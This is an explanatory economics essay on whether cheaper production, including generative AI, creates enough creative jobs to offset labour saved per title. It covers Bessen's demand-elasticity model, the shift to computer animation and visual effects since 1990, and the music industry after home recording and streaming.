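# Does cheaper production create enough creative jobs to offset automation? Earlier digital transitions and entry-level work in AI-assisted film and animation

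## How lower costs can raise or reduce employment

Films, games, songs and books have all become cheaper to make at various times, usually because a new tool let fewer people do the same work. The newest such tool is generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video from instructions. Economists worked out how lower production costs affect employment mainly by studying factories, and their reasoning applies to creative work with some changes. In creative work, the unit of output is the title, a single finished product such as a film, series, game or song.

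Some people, including the American film director Jon Erwin, argue that cheaper production will lead to so many more titles that more people will find paid work making them. Others argue that audiences and budgets are too limited to support that many titles, so output will not grow enough to offset the labour saved on each one, and total work will shrink.

The same disagreement runs through the wider debate on AI and jobs. Fortune (2026) reported an optimistic forecast from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Slok bases it on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that Britain burned more coal in total as steam engines came to need less of it for each task. He expects cheaper legal, accounting and consulting work to expand the market for those services in the same way. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment describes the opposing fear,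 that advanced systems may take over every task in some jobs. Both things can happen at once in different trades. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) estimated that AI had reduced US employment by a net total of roughly 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, with gains where AI assists workers offsetting only part of the losses where it replaces them. This economy-wide figure averages over markets in which buyers respond very differently to lower prices, so it is weak evidence about film or music.

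### Titles multiplied by labour per title

For any creative trade, the amount of paid work follows from a piece of accounting:

total paid work = number of titles made × labour per title

Labour per title is the paid working time needed to make one title. An industry that makes 20 films a year at 100,000 paid hours each provides 2 million hours of work. If a new tool halves the hours per film, the industry must make 40 films a year to provide as much work as before. Economists would call this a full offset, meaning that output grows enough to keep total paid work at least where it was before the cost fell. A 75% fall in labour per title requires four times as many titles, a 90% fall ten times as many, and a 99% fall a hundred times as many.

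The equation shows which quantities to look for, but it cannot forecast them because it is true by definition. Labour per title is an average, so it falls when thousands of very small productions enter a market, even if every established studio keeps employing the same people. A fall in the average therefore shows a loss of work only when total paid work has fallen too.

### Bessen's model

Whether output grows enough depends on how buyers respond to a lower price. The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, set out a simple model of this for a single industry, with cloth as the example. Let q stand for the quantity of cloth, L for the labour that makes it, and A for productivity, the amount of cloth that one unit of labour yields. Then

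q = A · L

Doubling A halves the labour needed for each yard. Bessen next assumes that producers compete until the price of a yard equals the cost of the labour in it. With w for the wage, the price is

p = w / A

Buyers want the quantity D(p) at that price, and producers make what buyers want, so D(p) = A · L. Rearranging gives employment:

L = D(p) / A

Higher productivity, A, has two opposite effects in this last equation. It reduces the labour needed for any given amount of cloth, because A is in the denominator. It also lowers the price, p, which raises demand, D(p).

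Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose productivity rises by 1% and the wage stays the same, so the price of cloth falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, people buy 2% more cloth but each yard needs 1% less labour, so employment rises by 1%. In general, a 1% rise in productivity changes employment by (elasticity − 1) percent. An elasticity of 0.5 reduces employment by 0.5%, and an elasticity of 1 leaves it unchanged, because buyers spend the same total on cloth as before.

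In Bessen's model, the elasticity of demand determines whether productivity growth raises or reduces employment, while the pace of that growth determines only how quickly employment changes. Faster technical change therefore need not destroy more jobs, though many people expect it to.

### Why elasticity falls as needs are met

Bessen explains the elasticity of demand with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who observed in 1844 that people put the same good to uses of very different value. When stone is expensive, builders buy it only for jobs where no other material will do. As it gets cheaper, they also use it in place of brick, and then to pave roads. The demand curve ranks all these uses by value, and at any price people buy the good for the uses worth more to them than that price.

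Suppose the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from $0 to $10 a yard. At a price of $9, only a tenth of the uses are worth paying for, so a cut to $8 doubles sales. The elasticity is 9 at a price of $9 and 1 at $5. At $1, buyers already have cloth for nine-tenths of its possible uses, and the elasticity is about 0.11. Bessen proves that under several other common distributions of value, including the bell curve, the elasticity is also greater than 1 above some price and less than 1 below it. An industry whose costs keep falling will therefore first add workers and later shed them.

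Cotton followed this course. In the early nineteenth century, as Bessen recounts in a shorter article, the average American adult had one set of clothing. Over the century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the labour used to make cloth roughly tripled. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, curtains and upholstery, and further price cuts did little to increase sales of cloth. American makers of broadwoven fabric employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports account for some of the later losses.

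Bessen estimated the elasticity at the start and the end of the available records for three industries:

| Industry | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these figures "very rough", with good reason. They come from fitting one smooth curve to a century or more of data for each industry. The curve fits closely, but long series that mostly move in one direction are easy to fit. The model also leaves out close substitutes, unless their prices hold fairly steady. That may be tolerable for cloth, but a film competes with other films, games and television, so a price cut can win customers for one company while the market as a whole hardly grows. Despite these doubts, all three industries show the same pattern, with demand responding strongly to lower prices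 when the product was scarce and weakly once it was plentiful.

Software is a more recent example. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, calculated that software output per American developer grew by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9% a year over the previous two decades. Total output grew faster, by about 9.3% a year, and the number of developers reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026. Demand therefore kept up with productivity, but it may have grown for reasons other than lower prices.

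Employment can rise, which is a full offset in the accounting sense, and still be lower than it would have been without the technology. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) compared growth in programming-heavy occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Employment kept growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before, even after adjustment for slowdowns in the industries that employ programmers.

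### When the technology replaces the worker

All of this assumes, as Bessen openly states, that the technology makes workers more productive without replacing them entirely. If a machine does the whole job, L is zero however much people buy. In defense of the assumption, Bessen notes that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the 2019 chapter, Bessen extends the assumption to AI for the next ten or twenty years on the ground that "today's AI fails miserably" at many tasks, but the AI systems of that time were far weaker than those of 2026. In a later paper on software, Bessen repeats the assumption and still expects people to be needed to design products and check that the software does what the design requires.

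*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulates a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for whole positions and firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. With a demand elasticity of 2 and AI priced at 70% of the human wage, firms expanded from 250 positions to 312. Even so, about 12 fewer people had jobs than in the same market without AI, because AI systems filled roughly a third of the positions. The loss was about 22 jobs at an elasticity of 1.5, about two at 4, and less than one at 8. Bessen's formula predicts gains in all of these cases. The simulation does not measure a real market, since its wages never adjust and its people have no skill that AI lacks. But it does show that elastic demand protects workers only if producing the extra output still requires them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reaches the same conclusion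 from theory, finding that cheaper work leads to more jobs in an occupation when demand for the work is elastic and technology cannot easily replace the worker.

On the same production, AI can make some workers more productive and leave others without a task. A director who uses it to try out twenty versions of a shot gets more done and is still indispensable. A background painter may have no task left on that film if an image model makes the backgrounds, and making a second film the same way will not bring the task back.

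### What a 90% saving requires

If a title costs $1 million, about $780,000 of that pays for labour and the rest covers equipment, locations, rights and other expenses. A new tool that cuts labour per title by 90% reduces the labour bill to $78,000. The other costs stay at $220,000, so the title now costs about $300,000, or 70% less. Output must rise tenfold to fully offset the lost work.

If the elasticity of demand stays constant, output grows by a factor equal to the old price divided by the new price, raised to the power of the elasticity. A tenfold rise in output therefore requires an elasticity equal to the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of that price ratio. If the price falls by 70% along with the cost, the ratio is 1/0.3 and the required elasticity is about 1.9. If buyers receive only half of the saving, the price falls by 35%, the ratio is 1/0.65, and the required elasticity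 rises to about 5.3. Simply multiplying the percentage price cut by the elasticity would give the wrong answer, because percentages compound over changes this large.

| Change in price | Elasticity needed for a tenfold rise in output |
|---|---|
| Down 90% (labour is the only cost, as in Bessen's model) | 1.0 |
| Down 70% (other costs stay the same) | 1.9 |
| Down 35% (half the saving reaches buyers) | 5.3 |
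| No change | No elasticity is high enough |

Bessen's threshold of 1 for the elasticity of demand holds only when labour is the whole cost and buyers get the whole saving. In a market as responsive as American cotton in 1810, with an elasticity of 2.13, a 70% price cut would raise output thirteenfold. If each unit took a tenth of the labour it had before, total work would rise by about 30%. With the same labour saving but only a 35% price cut, output would rise to two and a half times its original level, and three-quarters of the work would be gone. Both figures overstate the remaining work because they hold the elasticity constant, while according to Bessen it falls as the price does.

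In this example, total work falls even if studios with fixed budgets use the savings to make more titles, as is commonly argued and may well happen. A studio that spends the same total as before can make about 3.3 titles for the old price of one, but each needs a tenth of the labour, so total work falls to a third. The rest of the budget goes to the things that did not get cheaper.

### Where creative markets depart from the model

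Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price rather than being kept as profit. In Bessen's competitive market, producers pass on the whole saving, but cinemas pass on far less. According to Orbach and Einav (2007), in *Uniform prices for differentiated goods*, American cinemas have charged the same price for every film since the early 1970s. The legal scholar Harrison Reynolds notes in *Introducing Price Competition at the Box Office* that this holds even when production costs differ enormously. A producer who makes a film for a third of the usual budget therefore cannot sell tickets at a third of the usual price.

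Savings elsewhere in the business have not reliably reached audiences either. Digital delivery spared cinemas much of the work of handling reels, yet average Australian ticket prices rose by 78% between 2002 and 2022, while consumer prices rose by 65%, as Public Accountant noted. In streaming, S&P Global (2026) found that the average price of an entry-level plan had risen by 4.6% a year since 2020. Companies may have kept the savings or faced higher costs elsewhere, but these increases make it hard to assume that cheaper production will lower prices for viewers. Even if it does not, when producers compete hard for commissions, streaming services and distributors pay less for each title and may order more of them.

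Uniform pricing also makes it hard for economists to measure how audiences respond to price, because there are few price differences to study. De Roos and McKenzie (2014), in *Cheap Tuesdays and the demand for cinema*, got around this by studying Sydney, where most cinemas cut their prices one day a week. Their results suggest that the discount increased the total audience. Unlike cloth, which has to be made for each additional sale, an existing film can be watched by a thousand more people without any new production. Demand for viewing can therefore be elastic while demand for new titles, which creates the production jobs, is much less so.

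Viewing time also limits how much demand can grow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that Americans aged 15 and over spent 2.6 hours a day watching television in 2025, half of their 5.2 hours of leisure. If the number of titles rises tenfold and viewing time stays the same, the average title gets a tenth of its former audience. In the example above, a title still costs 30% of what it used to, so a tenth of the old revenue would leave most producers with a loss. The limit is somewhat flexible. The survey records only a person's main activity, so it may miss an episode watched on a phone over lunch. People also move time between pastimes, and leisure spent on games and computers rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. Still, people have far less room to increase their viewing time than nineteenth-century households had to buy more clothes.

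Companies may also reinvest savings in quality, making each title more elaborate rather than making it more cheaply or producing more titles. A studio that can make each shot in half the time may ask for twice as many shots, or for finer ones. Labour per title then falls by less than the tool would allow, or does not fall at all, and jobs survive without any increase in the number of titles. This is consistent with Bessen's account, since better quality can raise demand just as a lower price can. A Netflix spokesperson quoted in EMARKETER's *Streaming price hikes make ads the new main event* said the extra money from a price rise would help the company "reinvest in quality entertainment". Because that statement was a defence of higher prices, it is little evidence of where savings from cheaper production would go.

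Even a large increase in titles may support few jobs if most of them earn next to nothing. This can happen when earnings are concentrated, meaning that a few titles or creators take most of the revenue. For example, if a market of 1,000 games had total sales of $100 million and the top ten games took 80% of the money, the other 990 would share $20 million. That is about $20,000 each before costs, which would not pay one person a year's salary in most rich countries. Adding another 1,000 games to the bottom of this market would double the number of titles but create almost no paid work. Cloth doesn't have this problem, because one yard of it sells for about as much as the next.

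### Counting creative jobs

Whether the 990 struggling games provided jobs depends on what counts as a job. Official surveys count even very small amounts of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats people as employed if they did any paid work in the previous seven days or worked in their own business, so an illustrator who sold one drawing last week and an animator who worked sixty hours at a studio each count as one employed person. It classifies workers as full-time if they usually work 35 hours or more a week across all their jobs.

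Payroll figures, which come from employers' records, track staff jobs well but mostly miss freelancers, who make up much of the workforce in film and music. Counts of freelancers can overstate employment because they can include people who worked only one day alongside people with a year of steady contracts. Hobbyists who release songs or games for little or no money add to the number of titles, but unpaid work is not employment, even though they may hope for a career.

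A fair comparison of employment needs a common unit, such as the full-time equivalent, which is total paid time divided by one full-time working year. If a full-time year is 2,000 hours, ten freelance editors with 200 paid hours each amount to one full-time equivalent. A studio game that keeps 50 people busy for a year amounts to 50. If 500 people working alone each release a game and are paid for 40 of the hours they worked, their games provide 20,000 paid hours, or ten full-time equivalents. Counting titles would favour the solo developers 500 to one, even though the studio game provided five times as much paid work. Headcounts can also mislead when a company splits one steady job into four short contracts.

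An entry-level role is a paid job in which people with little or no professional experience learn the trade. The traditional example in animation is in-betweening, drawing the frames between an animator's key poses. Unpaid internships and solo projects that earn nothing do not count. Total employment is a poor measure of these roles because junior and senior jobs in the same occupation can move in opposite directions. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, reports this pattern among American software developers.

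Statistics seldom record workers' experience, so researchers usually use age instead. The Stanford payroll study summarised by AEI, an American think tank, treats workers aged 22 to 25 as entry-level. Age is a reasonable proxy for experience in office jobs that people enter straight from university, but it works less well in creative work, where a 24-year-old may already have six years of paid editing experience and a 35-year-old may be looking for a first film credit.

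## Computer animation and visual effects, 1990 to the early 2020s

Between about 1990 and 2005, American studios moved most of their animation, and a growing share of their film effects, from paper, paint and physical models to computers. Many tasks became much faster and a few disappeared. Making the same kind of film would have required fewer people, but the biggest films became more elaborate and their crews grew.

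### What computers replaced and what they added

In hand-drawn animation, an animator draws the key poses of a movement and an in-betweener draws the frames that connect them. Clean-up artists then redraw the rough sketches with a consistent line. Under the old method, inkers traced each drawing onto a transparent sheet called a cel, painters coloured the back of it, and a camera operator photographed the cels over a painted background.

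Studios began mechanising this work long before they had computers. For *One Hundred and One Dalmatians* (1961), Disney copied the animators' drawings onto cels with Xerox machines, which replaced most of its inkers, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. Painters still coloured the cels by hand. In 1986 Disney hired Pixar, then a small computer company, to make the whole process cheaper, according to Animation Obsessive's *When Disney Went Digital*. The two companies built the Computer Animation Production System, or CAPS, which let artists colour scanned drawings on a screen and combine the layers digitally, a step called compositing. Disney tried it on one scene of *The Little Mermaid* (1989) and then made *The Rescuers Down Under* (1990) without any cels, as People Behind the Pixels' *CAPS (Computer Animation Production System)* records.

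CAPS left the drawing to people, but Pixar's *Toy Story* (1995), the first fully computer-animated feature, eliminated much of that work too. In *The Toy Story Story*, the journalist Burr Snider (1995) described how Pixar's animators posed a three-dimensional model at certain frames, called key frames, and had software generate the frames between them. An animator could slow an arm movement by 15% by moving a key frame, instead of erasing and redoing the drawings as in hand-drawn animation.

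Ralph Eggleston, the art director of *Toy Story*, told Snider, "It's actually not any easier or cheaper or faster with computers." Pixar's artists had to build computer models before anyone could animate them, and they made about 400 models and backgrounds for the film. They also gave each character the controls that animators use to move it, a job now called rigging. A dog named Scud had 43 controls in its mouth. Painters added scuffs and dirt to surfaces, and lighting artists placed virtual lamps around each set. Matching a character's face to the dialogue took about a week for an eight-second shot. Hundreds of processors then rendered the film, calculating the finished image for every frame.

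Effects for live-action films changed in a similar way. Computer models replaced many of the miniature ships and cities that model makers had built, and digital compositing replaced the optical printers that technicians had used to combine separate strips of film. The new methods required far more rotoscoping, in which artists trace an actor or object through the footage so that others can put computer images behind or around it. Hannan (2026) notes in *AI & the Film Industry* that AI now does this tracing far more efficiently. The shift to digital effects was fast. Snider estimates that fewer than six feature films used computer graphics in 1993, and that all but perhaps six used digital enhancement in 1995.

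### Animation jobs through boom and bust

In American television animation, most inking and painting went abroad before computers could do it. Studios began sending work to foreign subcontractors in the 1970s, according to *The ’50s through the ’90s*, a history by the Animation Guild, the union for animation workers in Los Angeles. A 1979 strike won a guarantee that local artists would get work first, but the union lost a second strike in 1982, and studios then sent virtually all television animation and ink-and-paint work overseas. The Los Angeles Times' *Cartoon Writers Hope to Ink Union Contract* (1988) reported that the union had lost more than half its members in five years, because studios in the Far East did the labour-intensive work for much less.

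This limits how many American jobs digital colouring can have destroyed. Steve Hulett, the guild's business representative, recalled in the comments on The Animation Guild's *Animation Employment, Fall 2009* (2009) that ink-and-paint workers made up a quarter of active members in 1988–89. The guild had about 700 active members then, so roughly 175 people held these jobs at union studios, and by 2009 nobody did.

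Meanwhile, other animation jobs multiplied. In 1987 only Disney and Don Bluth Productions were making animated features in the United States. Disney's feature animation staff then grew from 185 in 1989 to more than 1,400 in 1995, by Hulett's count, and Warner Bros., Fox and others opened feature animation divisions. CAPS reduced the labour needed for each Disney film in these years, but the new studios were trying to match hits such as *The Lion King* (1994), and there is little evidence that lower costs attracted them.

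The boom ended before the decade was over. Guild membership fell from a high of 2,800 in 1996 to about 1,500 in early 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Animation Drawing New Respect in Hollywood* (2002). Warner and Fox all but closed their animation units after a run of expensive flops. Deseret News reported that Disney had cut its animation staff from a peak of 2,200 in 1999 to 600 by the time it closed its Orlando studio in 2004, a closure that eliminated more than 250 jobs. Disney had already closed its studios in Paris and Tokyo. In 2005 it announced that it would close its Australian studio, its last unit for hand-drawn animation, a decision the animation historian John Canemaker lamented in *Pen succumbs to power of pixel*.

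Computers account for only part of these losses. Competition between studios had pushed animators' salaries up sharply, and in 2001 Disney cut its animators' pay by 30% to 50%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Confirms Animation Cuts* reported. Audiences had also turned to computer-animated films such as *Shrek* and *Monsters, Inc.* Studios released at least six animated features in 2001, and the head of Disney animation told the newspaper that the industry was making more of them than ever. The union shrank even as the number of titles rose, partly because computers reduced the work needed and partly because some work moved outside the union's reach, since Pixar was a non-union studio in northern California.

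Guild membership later recovered and reached a record in 2013, according to The Animation Guild's *2013* (2014). National figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about "special effects artists and animators", an occupation that includes work on games and advertising.

| Year | Animation Guild, Los Angeles | Special effects artists and animators employed in the US |
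|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 800 | |
| 1996 | 2,800 | |
| 2001 | | 30,530 |
| 2002 | about 1,500 | |
| 2005 | | 23,790 |
| 2008 | 2,376 | 31,500 |
| 2011 | 2,622 | 28,400 |
| 2013 | 2,924 | |
| 2016 | 3,794 | |
| 2020 | | 26,460 |
| 2023 | | 29,940 |

The guild's figures cover members in some years and people at work in others, so small changes mean little. The guild's later growth also overstates the number of new jobs, because some of the more than 6,000 people it now represents are production workers who already had jobs when they voted to join. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported one such vote by a group of 177 at Nickelodeon.

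National employment in the occupation hardly changed over two decades. The difference between the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* is smaller than the survey's sampling error. But the number of these workers employed in film and video more than doubled, from 5,640 in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* to 12,280 in 2023. Much of that gain has since disappeared. The Bureau's October 2026 profile, *Special Effects Artists and Animators*, implies that film and video companies employed only about 5,000 of these workers in 2025. The profile also reports that 63% of the occupation is self-employed, a group excluded from the employer survey behind the earlier figures.

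### Did films become cheaper?

At first, computer animation needed smaller crews. Ann Daly, DreamWorks' head of feature animation, told Animation Magazine (2003) that a computer-animated film took about 100 fewer people than one that combined drawing with computer work. *Five Facts*, an infographic from the costume shop Costume SuperCenter, gives a much larger gap. It lists 110 staff and $30 million for *Toy Story*, and nearly eight times the staff and $15 million more for *The Lion King*.

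Even if those figures are right, a smaller staff may not have meant less labour. Snider wrote that more than 100 people had worked on *Toy Story* for over four years. If all 110 stayed for four years, they did 440 person-years of work, which 850 people could do in about six months. Studios could also save money without computers. Deseret News reported that Disney's hand-drawn *Lilo & Stitch* (2002) cost about $80 million, while *Treasure Planet*, from the same year, cost $140 million.

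Any savings Pixar made at first did not last. *Toy Story 3* and *Toy Story 4* cost a reported $200 million each and *Toy Story 5* cost $250 million, according to ComingSoon's *Toy Story 5’s Budget Makes It 1 of the Most Expensive Animated*. Consumer prices have a little more than doubled since 1995, so the fifth film cost about four times as much as the first in real terms.

Star Wars is a more extreme case. In McKinsey's *Lights, camera, algorithm*, a consultant at the firm compares the 1977 film, which cost about $60 million in today's money, with *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), which cost around $600 million. The larger figure matches the gross cost of $593.7 million in Disney's filings, but SlashFilm's *Disney Spent Nearly $600 Million Making The Most Divisive Star Wars Movie* reports that the British government reimbursed $103.8 million of it. McKinsey also seems to have adjusted only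 the older budget for inflation. In 2019 money, the first film cost about $47 million and the later one about $490 million after the reimbursement, which is still about a tenfold increase.

This does not mean that effects crews grew tenfold. *The Rise of Skywalker* had more than 2,000 effects shots, but it also had large physical sets, reshoots and rewrites, as World of Reel (2025) notes. Reported budgets can also be badly wrong. Before the filings became public, the usual estimate for this film was about $275 million, and the published figures for Pixar's films have not been checked against filings.

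Crew credits are a more direct guide to labour. In *How has the average Hollywood movie crew changed?*, the film researcher Stephen Follows counted the credits on the 200 highest-grossing films in the United States each year. The average rose 77%, from 350 in 1997 to 620 in 2016. Credits in post-production, which includes visual effects, rose 129%. His *Which film jobs are increasing and which are decreasing?* used a wider sample of 7,905 cinema releases and found that the average film had four times as many visual effects workers in 2018 as in 2000. The number of films released each year was also rising.

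Credits do not measure working time, since someone who worked for a day counts the same as someone who worked for a year. Studios also limit how many names an effects company may submit, although many of the people left out add their own credits to the online database Follows used. Better record-keeping could explain part of the 77% rise, but it is less likely to explain a fourfold rise in a single department while credits for optical effects and handling film negatives declined.

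Physical effects, such as wind, rain and explosions, was the only department to shrink in Follows's first study. But the effects supervisor Neil Corbould told VFX Voice that crews of 15 or 20 at the time of *Superman* (1978) had grown to 80 or 90 on films of similar size. He was describing blockbusters over a longer period, while Follows took averages across 200 films a year, so physical effects crews may have grown on the largest productions and shrunk on the average film.

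### Competing on spectacle

Cinema tickets do not get cheaper when films do, so studios compete for audiences by showing them something new. When computers made each effect cheaper, studios ordered more effects and more difficult ones. Once one studio had done this, its rivals had to do the same or their films would look dated. Follows judges that the vast majority of digital effects are new kinds of image, and that only some replace physical work by crews.

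Pixar's use of computing power illustrates reinvestment in quality. The studio rendered *Toy Story* on 300 processors, at 2 to 15 hours a frame. Fortune (2015) reported that it used about 3,000 processors for *The Incredibles* and *Cars* in the mid-2000s and about 20,000 for *Inside Out*. Processors also became much faster over those twenty years, yet rendering stayed slow because artists kept adding detail. One frame of *Toy Story 4* took more than 1,200 hours of processor time, according to Creative Bloq's *8 mind-boggling facts about the making of Toy Story 4*, partly because a chandelier filled half the frame.

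More detailed images need more labour as well as more processing power. On the first *Toy Story*, Pixar stylised its human characters because realistic hair and skin were too difficult. For *Toy Story 5*, the crew spent more than a year on a single horse whose muscles move under its skin (VFX Voice, *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology*, 2026). New software could render images up to nine times faster while artists worked on them, but the directors asked for scenes with 50 Buzz Lightyears and 50 toy horses. The first shots with all 100 characters crashed the system.

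Only films with very large audiences can pay for this kind of work. Fortune (2026) reported that *Toy Story 5* took $312 million on its opening weekend without covering its production and marketing costs. Crew jobs are therefore concentrated in the biggest productions. In a sample of 8,095 films, Follows found that 92 (1.1%) provided 10% of all crew credits, while half had fewer than 168 credits each. An extra small film raises the number of films by one but provides only a small fraction of the work that an extra blockbuster would.

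### Where the work went

The average film's visual effects crew quadrupled in size, but the number of American employees in the occupation stayed about the same. Film credits include freelancers and people in other countries, whom the employment figure excludes. Much of the new work was done abroad.

Rotoscoping takes many hours and requires little contact with the director, so effects companies sent much of it to India, where wages were lower. Subsidies moved better-paid work as well. Britain reimburses up to 25.5% of what a film spends there if that is at least a tenth of its budget, according to Culture Slate's *Official Cost For 'Star Wars*. Disney made *Moana 2* in Canada, and a study reported by Cartoon Brew put the cost to California's economy at hundreds of millions of dollars. Illumination, an animation company owned by Universal, does much of its work in Paris.

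Rising demand did not protect American effects companies. Digital Domain filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Rhythm & Hues did so in February 2013, the month its work on *Life of Pi* won an Oscar. Effects companies usually agreed to a fixed price for a film, so they had to absorb the cost when the studio asked for changes. They were also bidding against rivals in countries with subsidies. The film studios captured much of the benefit of cheaper effects, and the effects companies were left with thin margins.

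Jobs also became less steady. In the 1990s studios had signed animators to long contracts. Hulett wrote that by 2009 only DreamWorks still did this, and the others hired people for one production and let them go when it ended. In 2013 even DreamWorks laid off more than 300 employees. Disney hired many of them for *Frozen* and laid people off again that autumn. The guild's record for 2013 probably overstates the recovery in full-time equivalents, because a headcount taken during the rush to finish *Frozen* would include people who had only a few months of work that year.

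### Beginners and displaced artists

In-betweening taught beginners to draw by having them study an experienced animator's poses and work out the movement between them. Capable in-betweeners could be promoted to assistant and then to animator. The paint department had fewer steps for promotion. One former painter recalled in Cartoon Research's *Animation Anecdotes* that inkers ranked above painters because inking took special skill, and that she had worked as an inker for a time. Studios also took on trainees. Hulett joined Disney's trainee programme in 1976, when many artists who had been there since the 1930s were retiring.

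Computers and outsourcing closed most of these routes. Charles Zembillas, president of the Animation Academy in Burbank, told Animation Magazine in 2003 that he had lost faith in classes on in-betweening three or four years earlier, because his students would not be able to get the jobs. Film studios still needed beginners for rotoscoping, simple modelling and other routine digital tasks. But rotoscoping soon closed as a route into the industry too, and many of the new entry-level jobs opened in Mumbai or Vancouver rather than Los Angeles.

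Employers also came to expect more of new recruits. Kevin Koch, then president of the guild, said in 2003 that people with production-ready computer skills might get several offers at once, but that studios had less of a "'we'll hire and train you' attitude". Some still trained newcomers. According to Animation World Network's *From Pencils to Pixels*, senior animators at Rhythm & Hues mentored junior ones, and new recruits accounted for about 30% of the training at DreamWorks in 2003. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists a bachelor's degree as the typical way into the occupation and no on-the-job training, so most new animators pay a college to teach them, whereas in-betweeners had learned while earning a wage.

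How artists who already had jobs fared depended largely on their role. Disney retrained many of its animators for *Chicken Little* (2005), and half of that film's crew came from hand-drawn animation, according to *Making The Leap*, a conference talk about the programme. At DreamWorks, background painters did well as lighting artists because they already understood how light falls on a scene. Effects animators, who drew flames and rain, had a harder time because computer effects involved a lot of programming. Some clean-up artists became computer animators. The nearest equivalent to clean-up was fixing places where digital objects pass through each other, but Koch thought this was so technical that it meant starting from scratch. He called digital ink and paint "a completely lost job category" for anyone who could not move into compositing.

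Retraining did not guarantee a job. The guild used a federal grant to train 800 members in software such as Maya, but hundreds of the traditional artists who were offered classes still lost their jobs when the studios stopped making hand-drawn films. Hulett estimated that 90% of the people who had worked in Disney's feature animation department in 1995 were gone by 2004. Some had found work at other studios, and others had left the trade. Steve Starr, who had animated at Disney for 26 years and earned more than $130,000 in good years, was 49 when the company laid him off in 2002. He sold his house and planned to take a computer animation course at a community college.

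## Recorded music after home studios and streaming

Film studios spent much of what computers saved them on more elaborate films, while in recorded music, lower costs mostly led to more titles. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, but sales were collapsing because many listeners had stopped paying for music. Both changes affected jobs, but only the increase in releases came from cheaper production.

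### Two falls in cost

Until the 1990s, a band that wanted a professional recording usually had to hire a commercial studio, with its soundproofed rooms, recording equipment and staff. A record company normally paid the bill and took it out of the band's royalties. Software then took over much of the equipment's work. Pro Tools, a program for recording and editing sound, came out in 1991 and sold mainly to professionals. In 2004 Apple released GarageBand, a simpler program that it included with new Macs. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) compares GarageBand's functions to those of a recording studio, although users still need to find a quiet room and do without an experienced engineer or hire one.

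Distribution became cheaper at about the same time. Record companies had previously had to press discs, ship them to shops and take back unsold copies. Apple's iTunes Store began selling downloads in 2003, and Spotify, launched in 2008, offered a whole catalogue for a monthly fee. Musicians can now pay a distributor a small sum to put a song on all the main services. Waldfogel considers cheaper distribution the more important of the two changes, because record companies had controlled both promotion and access to shops. Listeners took more than a decade to switch. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, CDs were still the industry's main source of income in 2014, but streaming brought in 69% of revenue by 2024.

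### More releases, less money

Napster, a file-sharing service launched in 1999, let people copy songs for free. Physical sales fell by more than 60% between 2001 and 2010, a loss of $14 billion a year, while digital sales grew from zero to only about $4 billion (World Economic Forum, 2023). Even customers who paid often spent less, because iTunes let them buy one song instead of the whole album.

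| Period | New music | Worldwide revenue from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Rising | More than $22 billion by 1999 |
| 2000 to 2014 | Tripled in the US from 2000 to 2008 | Down to $13.1 billion in 2014 |
| 2015 to 2026 | About 95,000 new tracks a day on the streaming service Deezer in April 2026, besides those made entirely by AI | Up to $31.7 billion in 2025 |

The first two figures for new music come from sales data and the last comes from uploads, so the table shows the direction of the change more reliably than the size of the change.

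Piracy and single-song sales reduced what a recording earned without reducing the work of making it. If nothing else had changed, record companies would probably have released less music. *Digitization and the Quality of New Media Products*, an earlier chapter by Waldfogel, suggests that the quality of new music held up anyway because cheaper production, promotion and distribution let more firms bring music to market. The growth in releases is therefore evidence of lower costs, while the collapse in revenue mostly reflects piracy and lower prices.

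The recovery after 2014 came from subscriptions. IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, reports 837 million users of paid accounts and eleven straight years of revenue growth in its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). Adjusted for American inflation, though, revenue in 2025 was still about a quarter below its 1999 level. Subscribers pay the same fee however many songs exist. Services generally divide the money according to how often people play each track, so a new song earns its share largely at the expense of other songs, unless it persuades someone to subscribe.

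### Why unpromising songs can be worth releasing

When costs were high, record companies would have rejected most of the extra songs as too risky. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, argue that listeners gain a lot from such songs because nobody can reliably pick hits in advance. Suppose a label has 300 demos and can afford to record 100. If it could predict their popularity perfectly, it would record the 100 most popular, and a fall in costs would add only less popular songs. In practice its predictions are partly wrong, so some of the other 200 will be hits.

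Aguiar and Waldfogel tested this with sales of nearly four million digital singles by about 75,000 artists in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries from 2006 to 2011. They first estimated how readily buyers substitute one song for another, then predicted how popular each new American song would be, using facts a label would know beforehand, such as the artist's past sales, genre and record company. The predictions explained only about a third of the variation in songs' actual appeal.

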